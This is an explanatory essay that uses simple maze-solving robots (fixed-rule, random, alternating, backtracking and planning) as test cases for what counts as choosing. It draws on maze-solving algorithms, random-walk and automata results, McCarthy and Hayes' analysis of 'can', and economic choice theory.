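# When Does a Simple Decision Procedure Choose? Fixed, Random, Alternating and Memory-Based Maze Robots

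## What do the robots do at a fork?

A maze-solving robot is a small machine that finds its way through a maze without anyone steering it. Engineers have raced them in contests since the late 1970s, and teachers use them for early programming lessons. Much of the design comes down to what the robot does where corridors meet. It can follow a fixed rule, such as always bearing right. It can also pick a corridor at random, alternate between left and right, or use a record of where it has been. Builders describe nearly all of these robots as choosing, or deciding, which way to go. Whether any of them does depends on what choosing is, and philosophers, economists, psychologists and AI researchers have given quite different accounts of it. The robots make good test cases because anyone can read the whole program, and every turn comes from a rule that fits in a few sentences.

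### The word in use

The robotics company Pololu sells a small robot, the 3pi, that drives along black lines arranged as a maze, and publishes a maze-solving program for it. The program's central function, as printed in Pololu's *Left Hand on the Wall*, is `select_turn`. In a comment above the function, the programmers wrote that it "decides which way to turn", and in another inside it they wrote, "Make a decision about how to turn."

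A short series of conditions follows that second comment. The function receives three yes-or-no values, one each for an exit on the left, straight ahead and on the right. It returns L if there is an exit on the left, otherwise S if the way straight ahead is open, otherwise R if there is an exit on the right. If all three are closed, it returns B, for back. Each of the eight possible combinations produces exactly one letter. Four produce L, two produce S, one produces R and one produces B. The function has no information about where the maze ends or which turns the robot made earlier, and it ranks the exits only by their order from left to right. It also runs, and the robot records a letter, at bends where there is only one way forward. Pololu's *Simplifying the Solution* points out that in a zigzag passage with no side exits, the robot's display fills with alternating Rs and Ls.

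Other makers also describe their robots as deciding or choosing. ELECFREAKS's *Robot PU Maze Runner*, a tutorial for a robot that follows a wall by sonar, says the robot needs no full map and "just needs to decide" whether to turn, go forward or turn round. *Robots and Maze*, a web page that simulates nine types of maze robot, says its most primitive model, which has no memory, "randomly chooses" a direction. Another of its robots always checks west, south, east and north in that order, and the page calls this the robot's "decision making".

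The name `select_turn` is no evidence that anything in the robot chooses, because a function's name is a label for human readers. If Pololu renamed it `leftmost_exit`, the 3pi would drive exactly as before. Still, the programmers are not misusing English. Merriam-Webster first defines *choose* as "to select freely and after consideration", which requires more than a series of conditional checks, but it also lists the less demanding senses of deciding and making a selection. The first definition in the American Heritage Dictionary is also undemanding, selecting from a number of possible alternatives. At a junction with exits to the left and right, `select_turn` returns one of two letters, either of which would have sent the robot down a real corridor. That is arguably a selection from alternatives, but it involves no consideration, and it is not yet clear what "freely" would mean for a 3pi.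 Ordinary usage therefore permits both saying that the robot chooses and denying it.

Psychologists have called a fork in a maze a "choice-point". In 1937 Edward Tolman, who studied how rats learn, told the American Psychological Association that everything important in psychology could in essence be investigated through what determines a rat's behaviour "at a choice-point in a maze", as Goodwin (2012) recounts in *A-mazing research*. "Fork" is a more neutral term for comparing robots, because "choice-point" implies that whatever passes through makes a choice.

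### One small maze

A fork is a place in the maze with more than one way onward, not counting the way the robot came. The maze below has two forks, A and B.

```
             E
             |
D1 --- A --- B
       |     |
       S     D2
```

North is at the top. A corridor runs north from the entrance, S, to fork A. Fork A leads west to a dead end, D1, and east to fork B. Fork B leads north to the exit, E, and south to a second dead end, D2. The door at S shuts behind the robot as it enters, so S is also a dead end for a robot that returns to it. The maze has five corridors and no loops. The length of a run is the number of corridors the robot walks, counting a corridor again each time the robot goes back over it.

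An option is a way onward that the robot could physically take. Three corridors meet at A and three at B, so a robot arriving at either fork from any side has two options, though it may not detect both. Pololu's *The Main Loop(s)* shows that the 3pi's program records an exit on the left if the outermost sensor on that side reads above 100. A line too faint to reach 100 might still lead somewhere the robot could go, but `select_turn` would run as though that option did not exist.

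Internal state is whatever the robot carries from one moment to the next that can affect its next move. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) use an automated taxi to explain why it is needed. On older cars, brake lights and tail lights can be hard to tell apart in a single camera image, so the taxi's program has to keep the previous image and check whether two red lights have just come on. When two situations look the same to the sensors but call for different actions, only information kept from earlier can distinguish them. When the current sensor reading is enough, the robot can use a situation-action rule, which goes straight from the present situation to an action without considering what the action would bring about. Examples include Russell and Norvig's "if the car in front is braking, start braking" and the ladder in `select_turn`.

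The dictionary's use of "freely" makes two terms from philosophy relevant. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of things at one time fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from predictability and from fate. A deterministic world could be too complicated for anyone inside it to predict, and nothing in it need happen "no matter what we do". Programmers use the word in a different sense. They call an algorithm deterministic if the same readings and the same internal state always yield the same move, so a robot could run a deterministic program even in a world where determinism is false.

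Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. It answers a worry that comes with a maze-like image. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), it is natural to picture the future of someone who acts freely as a garden of forking paths, with more than one path leading on from a single past, and determinism leaves only one. Each fork in that garden is a moment with more than one possible future, whereas Fork A is a place in the maze. It has two corridors leading onward whether or not determinism is true, and both are options in the physical sense. The layout of the maze does not settle whether the robot could have taken the other corridor with everything in the world, itself included, exactly as it was.

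### The five robots

The fixed-rule robot takes the rightmost way onward at every fork and turns round at dead ends. The 3pi on its first run and the robot in Yozh's programming guide, *Maze runner*, follow the mirror-image rule and take the leftmost open passage at every junction. From S, the fixed-rule robot drives north to A and turns right to B. It arrives at B heading east, so the rightmost way is south, into D2, a dead end. It turns round and returns to B, now heading north. It can go left, back towards A, or straight ahead. Straight ahead is further right, so it goes that way and reaches the exit, E. The run is S-A-B-D2-B-E, five corridors.

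The robot left B by different corridors on its two visits, although its rule never changed and it kept no record of having been there. This happened because "right" means the robot's own right, and it entered B facing a different way the second time. A rule stated in compass directions would behave differently. For example, a robot without memory that always preferred west, then south, then east, then north would turn into D1 every time it came up from S and would never reach B.

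The random robot picks among the ways onward with equal probability and turns round at dead ends. Research Kitchen's *Maze solving*, a classroom exercise, calls this rule Random Mouse and specifies that the robot chooses among left, right and straight ahead, reversing only when all three are blocked. The most primitive robot in *Robots and Maze* instead chooses afresh on every round from all available directions, so it can go back and forth in the middle of a corridor. In the small maze, the random robot in effect tosses a fair coin each time it reaches a fork. One run in four goes straight to the exit by S-A-B-E, which is three corridors. Another might go S-A-D1-A-S-A-B-E, which is seven. Runs have no maximum length, but the average is 25/3 corridors, or about 8.3.

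The alternating robot takes the more leftward way at one fork and the more rightward way at the next, and turns round at dead ends. Its only internal state is the direction of its last turn at a fork, which dead ends do not change. Straight ahead counts as leftward if the other option is to the right, and as rightward if the other option is to the left. The builder has to set the direction of the first turn, and the outcome in this maze depends entirely on that setting.

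If the alternating robot starts with a right turn, it goes right at A and left at B, reaching the exit after three corridors (S-A-B-E). If it starts with a left turn, it enters D1, turns round and returns to A heading east. There it can go straight ahead to B or right to S. Its next turn must be to the right, so it goes to S, finds the door shut, turns round and heads back to A. Its next turn is now to the left, as it was at the start, so it repeats the same four corridors forever and never reaches B, which is one corridor from A.

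The backtracking robot is one of two robots here that people would call memory-based. It marks each corridor as it goes. At a fork it takes a way onward that it has not yet tried, and when none is left it goes back along the corridor it first arrived by. It turns round at dead ends, and in a maze with loops it would also turn back whenever a new corridor led to a place it had already marked. The rule needs some order for untried ways. If the robot tries the leftmost first, it goes from S to A, left into D1 and back to A. The corridor to S is marked and the corridor to B is not, so it goes on to B. There it takes the leftmost untried way, north, and reaches the exit. The run is S-A-D1-A-B-E, five corridors.

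The 3pi would take the same route, although it follows a left-hand rule and doesn't use a record to decide its turns. After returning from D1 to A, it would also go on to B, because B is further to its left than S is. The other machine makes that move because of a mark.

The backtracking robot's marks remain after its run. Research Kitchen suggests painting a corridor in one colour on the first pass and in a second colour on the next, so that at the end the corridors with only the first colour show the route from start to finish. In the small maze, the robot has passed through the corridor to D1 twice and through S-A, A-B and B-E once. Together with the layout of the forks, these marks make a map of the whole maze except the corridor south of B, which the robot never entered.

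The planning robot starts with that map. Before it moves, its program follows each route on the map, noting where it leads and counting the corridors. The robot then drives the shortest route to the exit. If two were equally short, it would take the one that bears left first. Left at A ends in D1. Right at A and then right at B leads to the unexplored corridor. Right at A and then left at B reaches E after three corridors. E is one corridor from B, so no route through the unexplored part of the maze could be shorter, and the robot drives S-A-B-E.

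### Recording the past and comparing futures

"Memory-based" covers two procedures, which are easy to confuse because a robot often does the first so that it can do the second. The backtracking robot records where it has been, and at each fork its program checks which corridors are marked, without working out what would happen if the robot took one of them. The planning robot's program predicts what would happen on each route on the map, and these predictions determine where the robot goes.

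Russell and Norvig make the same distinction. In their example, a taxi reaches a junction where it can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The correct choice depends on where the passenger wants to go, so information about the current state of the road isn't enough to determine it. In their view, a program that has a goal and predicts what each action would lead to is "fundamentally different" from one that runs on situation-action rules, with or without internal state. In the rule-driven program, the designer has worked out the right action beforehand. By that standard, the backtracking robot belongs with the alternating and fixed-rule robots. It has a much richer internal state than either, but a rule still determines its movement directly from the marks.

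The 3pi uses a record of its turns to improve its driving, without ever comparing possible routes. While it explores, its program stores a letter for every turn, and after each dead end it shortens the list. In the small maze the robot would turn left at A, turn back at D1 and go straight on through A, which gives L, B, S. Pololu's program adds up the angles of the three turns, 270, 180 and 0 degrees clockwise, and subtracts a full circle to get 90, a right turn. It replaces the three letters with a single R. The left turn at B adds an L, so the list reads RL when the robot reaches the exit. On its second run the 3pi follows the list, right and then left, and reaches the exit in three corridors instead of five. If somebody moved the finish from E to D1, the 3pi would keep driving to E until it explored again, whereas the planning robot would need only the new destination to turn left at A.

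A robot can come to drive the shortest run, S-A-B-E, in at least five ways. The planning robot drives it after comparing routes, and the 3pi drives it from a shortened list of old turns. The alternating robot drives it if its builder happened to set the first turn to the right, and the random robot drives it one time in four. Research Kitchen describes a fifth way, which it calls the simplest and least interesting, in which the programmer solves the maze by eye and types in the moves. All five runs follow the same corridors. Which of them, if any, contain a choice? The same question applies to the longer runs, such as the fixed-rule robot's detour through D2 or the alternating robot's endless trips between D1 and S.

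## Which mazes can each robot solve, and how much memory does it need?

The small maze is easy because it has no loops and its entrance and exit both lie on the outer wall. Every robot in the series can get out of it, except the alternating robot when its builder sets the first turn to the left. Other mazes are harder for some of these procedures than for others, and mathematicians have proved many results about which procedures fail and how much memory they would need to succeed.

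### Keeping a hand on the wall

The fixed-rule robot moves like a person who keeps their right hand on the wall. In the small maze all the walls are connected, so the robot eventually follows every part of them. If the exit were closed, the robot would drive S-A-B-D2-B-E-B-A-D1-A-S, travelling along each corridor once in each direction, and then repeat the route. The exit is on this route, so the robot always reaches it. The same argument works for any maze without loops.

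Now suppose a builder extends the dead end D2 round a corner until it meets the corridor from S to A, at a new fork, C:

```
             E
             |
D1 --- A --- B
       |     |
       C ----+
       |
       S
```

The walls inside the loop form a block that touches no other wall. A robot that enters at S still reaches E by turning right at C, following the new corridor round to B and going straight on. But a robot that starts between C and A, facing north, has its right hand on the block. It turns right at A, B and C and circles the block forever, even though B is one corridor from the exit.

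A robot that starts at S cannot enter this circle, because at each fork the rule pairs every way in with a different way out. At A, for example, a robot from C goes to B, a robot from B goes to D1, and a robot from D1 goes to C. Two routes therefore never merge, so a robot can only repeat a circuit that it was on from the start. From S, that circuit follows the outer walls and passes any exit in them. *Escape the Maze*, a University of Illinois programming lab for beginners, has students convince a partner that loops can trap a wall-follower, but not if the start and the end are both on the exterior wall.

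The guarantee no longer holds when the goal is somewhere in the middle of the maze. For example, if E is locked and the goal is in an alcove cut into the block, opening off the corridor between A and B, the robot from S passes the alcove once on every tour. It is always heading west there, with the opening on its left, and it never turns in. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) warns more generally that a wall-follower may loop endlessly when disconnected obstacles lie between the start and the goal.

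### Counting turns

The Pledge algorithm, named after Jon Pledge of Exeter, gets a robot away from a free-standing block. The builder fixes one preferred direction, say north. The robot drives north until a wall blocks it, then follows the wall, keeping it on its right, and counts its quarter turns, adding one for each right turn and subtracting one for each left. When the total returns to zero, the robot leaves the wall and drives north again.

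Suppose this robot starts where the fixed-rule robot got trapped, between C and A and facing north. It meets the wall at A and turns left, bringing the total to −1. At D1 it turns round with two more lefts (−3). It turns right at A (−2), drives south past C to S and turns round again (−4). It now faces north, but the total is not zero, so it keeps following the wall. It turns right at C (−3) and left at the bend (−4), then drives through B to E.

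A robot that checked only its compass would have left the wall at S. It would have driven north to A, met the same wall, and repeated the trip to D1 and S forever. *Local Navigation*, a chapter of a robotics textbook, shows the same failure with a G-shaped obstacle. After four left turns the robot is facing north again, and it drives into the wall it has just been following.

The total works because the two kinds of wall change it in opposite directions. On a lap round a free-standing block, with the block on its right, the robot makes four more right turns than left turns, so a total that began at −1 must reach zero before the lap ends, and the robot leaves the wall. On a lap round the inside of the outer wall, it makes four more left turns than right turns, so the total falls with each lap and the robot follows the wall until it reaches the exit. According to *Pledge's Algorithm* (Klein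 and Kamphans, 2011), the method gets a robot out of any planar labyrinth. However, *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* notes that a Pledge robot looking for a fixed spot, rather than an exit, could miss it entirely in a wide open space.

### Tossing a coin

The random robot in the small maze needs 25/3 corridors on average, and a few lines of algebra show why. What can happen next depends on the fork and also on how the robot arrived there, because it never goes straight back the way it came. *On defining Kemeny's constant for non-backtracking random walks* (2025) handles such walks by treating each corridor in each direction as a separate situation, and the same trick works here. Write A(S) for the average number of corridors still ahead of a robot that has just arrived at A from S, and likewise for the other arrivals. A trip into a dead end and back costs two corridors,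 so:

```
A(S)  = ½ (2 + A(D1)) + ½ (1 + B(A))
A(D1) = ½ (2 + A(S))  + ½ (1 + B(A))
A(B)  = ½ (2 + A(S))  + ½ (2 + A(D1))
B(A)  = ½ (1)         + ½ (2 + B(D2))
B(D2) = ½ (1)         + ½ (1 + A(B))
```

The first two equations are symmetric, so A(S) and A(D1) have the same value, a. The first equation then gives a = 3 + B(A), and the third gives A(B) = 2 + a. Working back through the last two equations gives B(D2) = 2 + a/2 and then B(A) = 5/2 + a/4. Hence a = 11/2 + a/4, so a = 22/3. Adding the first corridor, from S to A, gives 25/3.

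The fixed-rule robot takes five corridors, which fits the claim in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* that a wall-follower beats a random robot where the walls connect. The paper's word "guarantee" is too strong, because one random run in four takes only three corridors.

Mathematicians have mostly studied the simple random walk, which chooses with equal probability among all the corridors at a junction, including the one it has just come along. *Vacant sets and vacant nets* (2014) describes the random robot's rule as the non-backtracking alternative, which goes back along its last corridor only when there is no other way to go. In the small maze, a simple random walk takes 15 corridors on average to get from S to E, nearly twice as many as the random robot. *Kemeny's constant for non-backtracking random walks* (2022) reports results suggesting that the non-backtracking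 walk also has shorter average travel times on many networks.

The best-known guarantee is for the simple walk. Aleliunas, Karp, Lipton, Lovász and Rackoff proved in 1979 that on a connected network with m corridors and n junctions, the expected number of steps to visit every junction is at most 2m(n−1), wherever the walk begins. Palacios (1990) gave a simpler proof in *On a result of aleliunas et al. concerning random walks on graphs*. Dead ends and doors count as junctions, so the small maze has m = 5 and n = 6, and the bound is 50 steps. For flat networks with a limit on how many corridors meet at a junction, Jonasson and Schramm (2000) showed in *On the Cover Time of Planar Graphs* that this expected number is at most 6n² and at least some constant times n(log n)². The random robot's average must be calculated separately, as above.

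It is easier to show that the random robot eventually gets out. From any position in the small maze, it has at least one chance in four of reaching E within the next four corridors. The chance that it is still inside after 40 corridors is therefore at most (3/4)¹⁰, or under 6 per cent. This chance shrinks towards zero as the run continues, so an endless run of unlucky tosses is conceivable but has probability zero. The same argument works for any finite maze with a reachable exit, although the chance of escape may be much lower than one in four and the number of corridors much larger than four.

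This argument requires a toss at every fork. The Illinois lab suggests a version with fewer tosses, in which the robot drives forward until it faces a wall and only then turns left or right at random. *Robots and Maze* includes a robot of this kind to show that it may never find the exit. With the entrance and exit of the small maze swapped, for example, the robot enters at E, drives straight south through B to D2, turns round, and drives straight back to E. It repeats this forever because it never faces a wall at B.

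Even when escape is certain, the time it takes can vary widely. In *Enclosure Escape using Randomized Wall-Following*, Korzec, at Brown University, tested a small wheeled robot that followed walls along curves of random size. It escaped the larger of two boxes in 36 seconds, then 40 seconds, then 2 minutes 20 seconds. On the slowest run, it twice randomly picked its widest curve when it was close to the exit and needed a tighter one.

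### Marking the corridors

The backtracking robot follows a version of a method by Charles Pierre Trémaux, a nineteenth-century French telegraph engineer. In Trémaux's method, the walker draws a line along a corridor on every pass and never enters a corridor that has two lines.

The walker can therefore never walk a corridor three times. Less obviously, the walker also never gets stuck facing only corridors with two lines. A corridor gets its second line either at once, because it led nowhere new, or later, when the walker has finished with everything beyond it and comes back. So when a fork has no unmarked corridors left, exactly one corridor there still has a single line, and it leads back towards the start. Once the walker leaves by that corridor, every corridor at the fork has two lines, and the walker will not return there.

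When E is locked in the maze with the free-standing block, the backtracking robot drives S-C-A-D1-A-B-E-B-C-B-A-C-S, using each of the six corridors twice. When it returns to S, every corridor has two marks, which proves that there is no way out. The random robot could drive for a year without establishing that. The marks also solve the problem of the alcove, because the backtracking robot eventually tries every unmarked opening.

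In a large maze, marking corridors is much faster than choosing them at random. In a loopless maze with 1,000 junctions and 999 corridors, a robot using Trémaux's method crosses corridors at most 1,998 times, while the 1979 bound for the simple random walk is about two million crossings. Marking requires memory, either as paint on the floor or as data in a chip. A record of every corridor grows in proportion to the maze, and so does the planning robot's map.

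### How little memory is enough

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, however large its surroundings are. The fixed-rule robot has one state and the alternating robot has two. According to *Graph Exploration* (2024), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, designed a finite automaton that could explore any maze on a five-by-five grid. This raises the question of whether a more capable one could explore every maze.

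Lothar Budach proved in 1975 that no finite automaton, meaning a robot with a fixed number of states, can search every maze. *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths* (Hoffmann, 1981) states the result for finite mazes drawn on a plane. Every such robot fails on some maze, however many states it has, but no single maze defeats every robot, because someone could write a program for that maze. The Pledge robot is consistent with the theorem because its total can grow without limit as mazes get larger and more tightly wound, so no fixed number of states can store it.

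Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that a finite automaton can search every such maze if it has two pebbles, markers that it can put down, recognise and pick up again. They asked whether one pebble would be enough, and Hoffmann proved that it would not.

Blum and Kozen also gave a version with a counter in place of pebbles, which LaValle (2020) explains in *Algorithms for maze searching*. The robot follows walls, as the fixed-rule robot does, but it also tracks how far north it is of its starting point and whether each circuit it completes runs clockwise or anticlockwise. Tracking the direction takes hardly any memory, because a circuit that does not cross itself has either four more right turns than left or four more left turns than right, and a count that returns to zero after two can tell these apart. With both pieces of information, the robot can identify the westernmost of the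 southernmost corners on each free-standing block. It then behaves as though a thin wall ran south from that corner to whatever lies below. These imaginary walls join all the blocks to the outer wall, so wall-following works again. To cover open floor as well, the robot adds zigzags between the walls.

The counter needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the maze's size, so doubling the maze adds about one binary digit. Two pebbles can replace the counter because the distance between them can store a number, but they make the robot slower. According to *Tile Reconfiguration by a Finite Automaton* (2025), the number of steps grows with the square of the maze's size when the robot uses a counter, and with the cube when it uses pebbles.

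All this depends on the maze being flat. If corridors can pass over and under each other, two pebbles are not enough, and *Graph Exploration* reports that the number required rises extremely slowly with the number of junctions. Reingold (2008), in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space*, found a method for any network whose corridors run both ways. It needs no randomness, and its memory grows only logarithmically with the number of junctions. In outline, the program treats several steps through the maze as one, which creates short cuts between distant places, then reduces the number of ways out of each place to keep it manageable, and repeats. After enough rounds, any two connected places are only a few of these long steps apart, and the program can check every short route in turn. It recomputes each step when needed instead of storing the improved network, so its memory stays within a constant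 multiple of what it takes to store the name of one junction, which is only 20 binary digits in a maze with a million junctions.

Reingold's work also yields a fixed list of turns that leads a robot through every maze of a given size. Each turn is given as a number of corridors, counting round from the one the robot arrived by. Korzec had argued that a robot needs some randomness to be sure of escaping, because anyone who knows its precomputed moves can design an enclosure that traps it in a loop. Budach's theorem supports this for finite automata, but the argument fails for a robot that can work through a long enough list.

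*Solvability of Mazes by Blind Robots* (2018) shows that one endless sequence of instructions solves every finite maze, even if the robot has no sensors and receives no information about where it is. The sequence starts with moves that solve the first maze in a numbered list of all finite mazes. The next moves take a robot in the second maze to the exit from wherever the first set would have left it, and each later maze adds its own set in the same way. A robot in maze 500 may carry out 499 sets of instructions meant for other mazes, but it reaches the exit by the end of the 500th set at the latest.

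### Success and choosing

The results do not support the idea that robots that are better at solving mazes are closer to choosing. The random robot stores nothing, yet it eventually leaves any finite maze whose exit can be reached. The alternating robot has a memory but may go round the western half of the small maze forever. The blind robot solves every finite maze without registering any options, so judging by success would make it a better chooser than a wall-follower that detects every exit it passes.

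Success also depends on facts beyond the fork. When the fixed-rule robot turns right at A, the same sensor reading and the same rule produce the turn whether the robot is on its way to E or circling the block again. Whether that turn is a choice should depend only on what is true at A when the robot makes it. People lost in a hedge maze may take the wrong path at every fork, but we would still say they were choosing.

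## Is taking one way out of several already a choice?

The simplest answer is yes. When the fixed-rule robot arrives at A from S, corridors lead west and east, and it takes the east one. Nobody steers it, and with a different rule in its memory it would have gone west. On this thin view of choice, a robot chooses if several ways are open and its own workings determine which one it takes, and nothing more is required.

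This view still excludes some cases. Pololu's 3pi records a letter at every bend, but it has no choice there because a bend has only one way onward. A train reaches junctions with several ways onward, but a signaller decides which one it takes. MoK (2025), in *On the existence of options in a deterministic world*, asked an online philosophy forum how a deterministic brain could recognise two options at a fork in a maze. One member, noAxioms, argued that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, makes its own choices and a remote-controlled car does not. Another, Patterner, objected that the Roomba only follows its programming. noAxioms replied that the program is part of the Roomba, and nobody at the factory is steering it by remote control. That seems right. An engineer wrote the fixed-rule robot's rule, but the robot's own program produces the turn at A. A robot that followed arrows painted on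 the floor would be harder to classify, because whoever painted them had already picked the directions.

A defender of the thin view can add that people often choose with very little thought. Somebody who always orders the first dish on the menu has still chosen a dish. Considering the other dishes might lead to a better dinner, but on the thin view it would not make the order any more of a choice.

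### What the robot can do

The fixed-rule robot's program never sends it left when it comes up from S, so it may seem odd to say that the way left was open to it. As noAxioms pointed out, though, available paths are not the same thing as possible futures, and determinism reduces only the futures to one. (Christian List, a philosopher, argues that the number of possible futures depends on the level at which we describe the agent.)

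The thin view requires only a path that the robot can take. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, define this "can" precisely. They treat the world as a deterministic system of connected automata, in which each automaton's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. To determine what one automaton can do, they imagine disconnecting its output lines and sending arbitrary signals in place of its own. If some sequence of these signals would produce a result, the automaton can produce that result, even if its own program would send different signals.

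Their example has three automata, each holding 0 at the start. At every tick, the second adds to its number the signal from the first plus twice the signal from the third. The first sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, while the third always sends 0. The second goes from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, so it never holds 1. It would have held 1 if the first had sent a 1 at the first tick, so the first can make it hold 1. The third cannot, because the 2 from the first arrives whatever the third sends. When McCarthy (2000) revised the example, he wrote that the first automaton can do this "but won't", adapting the phrase "I can, but I won't" from Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

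If the fixed-rule robot's program were disconnected from its motors as it arrived at A, some sequence of motor signals would still drive it into D1. In this sense the robot can enter D1, although it won't. The same signals would drive any of the other four robots into D1 from the same spot, provided they have the same wheels and motors. What a robot can do in this sense therefore depends on its place in the maze, not on its program.

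McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive for people, and they show that what someone can do depends on where we make the cut between the agent and its surroundings. If we cut at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would do it. If we cut at the nerves that drive the muscles, the jump is no longer possible, but anyone can ride a unicycle. If we cut further in, between the will and the part of the brain that stores facts, people cannot dial a secret telephone number they do not know. A line-following robot can enter a corridor marked too faintly for its sensors to detect if we cut at the motor wires, but not if we cut just before a routine that steers only towards detected exits. McCarthy and Hayes do not think any one of these is the correct sense of "can". If we kept narrowing it, we would reach a sense in which people can do only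 what they actually do, and the word would have no use.

They similarly define causing: an automaton caused a result if changing its output would have prevented that result. By this test, the fixed-rule robot's program caused the robot to arrive at B. So both halves of the thin view have a definite meaning, and neither conflicts with determinism.

However, McCarthy and Hayes offered their "can" as a tool for a program that decides by reasoning. Such a program has not yet worked out what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat everything it could achieve as open. The fixed-rule robot does no such reasoning. McCarthy also did not later treat this kind of ability as enough for free will. In his 2000 paper, he distinguished having choices from being conscious of them, and said that consciousness of choices takes more structure. He credited a chess program with a minimal kind of free will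 because it considers alternative moves, but he credited an automobile with none, even though it can go almost anywhere if we cut the right lines in it.

### Menus and rankings

One economic definition of choice requires even less of what goes on inside the chooser. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a choice problem as any non-empty subset of a set of alternatives, in effect a menu. A choice function assigns to each menu one item on it. The function is rationalizable if the assigned item is the highest-ranked on every menu under the same ranking of the alternatives. With three alternatives there are 24 choice functions, of which six are rationalizable, one for each possible ranking.

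The fixed-rule robot behaves as if it ranked right above straight and straight above left, which is one of the six possible rankings. It turns right whenever it can, goes straight when only straight and left are open, and turns left only when nothing else is open. The 3pi has the reverse ranking on its first run.

This works only if the items on the menu are directions. Suppose they are corridors instead, and the exit at E is shut, so that the robot comes back to B from there as well:

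| Arrives at B from | Ways onward | Takes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D2 or E | D2 | right |
| D2 | E or A | E | straight ahead |
| E | A or D2 | A | right |

The robot takes D2 over E, E over A, and A over D2, which no ranking of the three corridors can produce. Osborne and Rubinstein give a similar case, a voter who orders the candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one. With five candidates, the voter picks the third. If the first two drop out, the voter picks the fourth, although the third is still running. A ranking of positions with the middle at the top explains these picks, but no ranking of the candidates does.

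A consistent ranking of corridors doesn't help much in a maze, either. The robot that always prefers west, then south, then east, then north ranks the corridors at A in the fixed order D1, S, B, so it never gets out.

The fixed-rule robot's apparent ranking is just the order in which its program checks the ways out. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough. This procedure is always rationalizable, and the ranking behind it lists the acceptable candidates in interview order. In the same way, a program that checks right, then straight ahead, then left, and takes the first open way will appear to rank them in that order.

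If the menu contains only directions, the alternating robot has no choice function, because it goes left at one two-way fork and right at the next. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, discuss two ways of handling such a case. One is to assign each menu the set of items the chooser sometimes takes from it, depending on circumstances the model leaves out. For the alternating robot, the set at a two-way fork contains both directions, as though the robot were indifferent between them. The other is to add more of the situation to the model. If we include the last turn, the inconsistency disappears. After a left turn the alternating robot follows the fixed-rule robot's ranking, and after a right turn it follows the 3pi's. This method carries some risk, because every occasion differs from every other in some respect, so a detailed enough description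 can make any behaviour consistent.

For the random robot, economists can use a probabilistic choice rule, which assigns a probability to each option on a menu instead of selecting one. At a fork with two ways onward, each has a probability of one half. The backtracking robot has an ordinary choice function if the menu includes which corridors the robot has marked, and so does the planning robot if we add its map and destination. A choice function or a probabilistic choice rule can therefore describe all five robots. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* explains more generally that a choice function can always model a decision maker, but a ranking can do so only if the choices meet a consistency condition.

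A choice function also doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the choices. Three robots could have the same function even if one checked a series of conditions, another looked up the menu in a table, and the third rated every exit and took the one with the highest score. This suits economists, who want to describe what people do without a theory of the brain. Osborne and Rubinstein say that people rarely maximise anything consciously, and that it is enough if they behave as if they did.

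That standard cannot show that anything is choosing. Economists begin with somebody they already take to be a chooser and ask whether the choices are consistent with one another. Revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose, has the same starting point. Rubinstein and Salant write that if economists treated the individual "as a robot" that takes in a menu and puts out an item, rationalizability would have no mental meaning. In their example, somebody receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer may conclude that this person prefers candidate A, when in fact the person ignores what is in the files and always takes the top one. We learn equally little about B from the fixed-rule robot's turn towards it. At the next fork, the same rule takes the robot into a dead end, although the exit is one corridor away on its left.

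### Choice points in programs

Programmers use "choice" in another sense, which does separate some of the robots. *Backtrack Programming Systems* (Tesler, Enea and Smith, 1971) describes ordinary decision statements, such as "if a is less than 0, do P, otherwise do Q", in which a definite condition fixes which way the computer continues. In other algorithms, the program cannot determine from what it has computed so far which way will succeed. The paper's example is a search for a path through a maze, where the program may have to try more than one branch of a fork before it finds one that works. The paper calls such a place a non-determined decision point, and programmers now usually call it a choice point. *Nondeterministic Machines* (Floyd, 1989), an unpublished draft, describes programs of this kind as offering multiple choices at certain points in a computation.

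An ordinary computer can run such a program by backtracking. It saves its current values before trying a branch, and if the branch leads to a dead end, it restores them and tries another. In the system that Tesler and colleagues describe, a variable named `choose` holds the address of the routine that produces the next branch.

The backtracking robot does this by driving, and every fork it reaches for the first time is a choice point. A program can restore its old values almost at once, but the robot has to drive back and cannot recover the battery charge it used. The planning robot's choice points all occur while it searches the map, before it sets off, so it has a single route to follow by the time it reaches A. The fixed-rule robot has only ordinary decision statements. It does return from D2 to B and leave by another corridor, which noAxioms counted as a way of doing otherwise, but its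 program kept no record that the other corridor was still untried.

Despite its name, the variable `choose` involves no weighing of branches. Tesler and colleagues say that for some problems the order of the branches may as well be arbitrary, and a computer can take the next one on a list. The program is as deterministic as `select_turn`. A choice point is a point where the search has several ways to continue and can come back for those it has not tried. This is a stricter condition than a choice function has to meet, because the other corridor must exist and the program must also keep track of it or be able to generate it later.

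### Counting the options

The fixed-rule robot has options at A in the sense that there are two corridors it could enter, but that doesn't mean it registers them. Early in MoK's thread, noAxioms set out a few lines of code to show how easily a deterministic machine can register its options. The robot takes a step and counts the ways forward, leaving out the way it came. If there are none, it turns round. If there is one, it goes that way. If there are more, it has several options. But noAxioms added that a program using the right-hand rule "doesn't even count options". It takes the first open way from the right without checking whether any others are open.

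This is a serious problem for the thin view. If somebody bricks up the corridor to D1, the fixed-rule robot still comes up from S, finds an exit on its right and turns right. But A is now only a bend, so according to the thin view the robot no longer chooses there, even though nothing in the robot has changed. The diner who always orders the first dish differs from the robot because they know there are other dishes and would notice if the menu had only one. Zebeden, another forum member, went further and said that the right-hand path is not an option at all unless one knows that one could also take the left.

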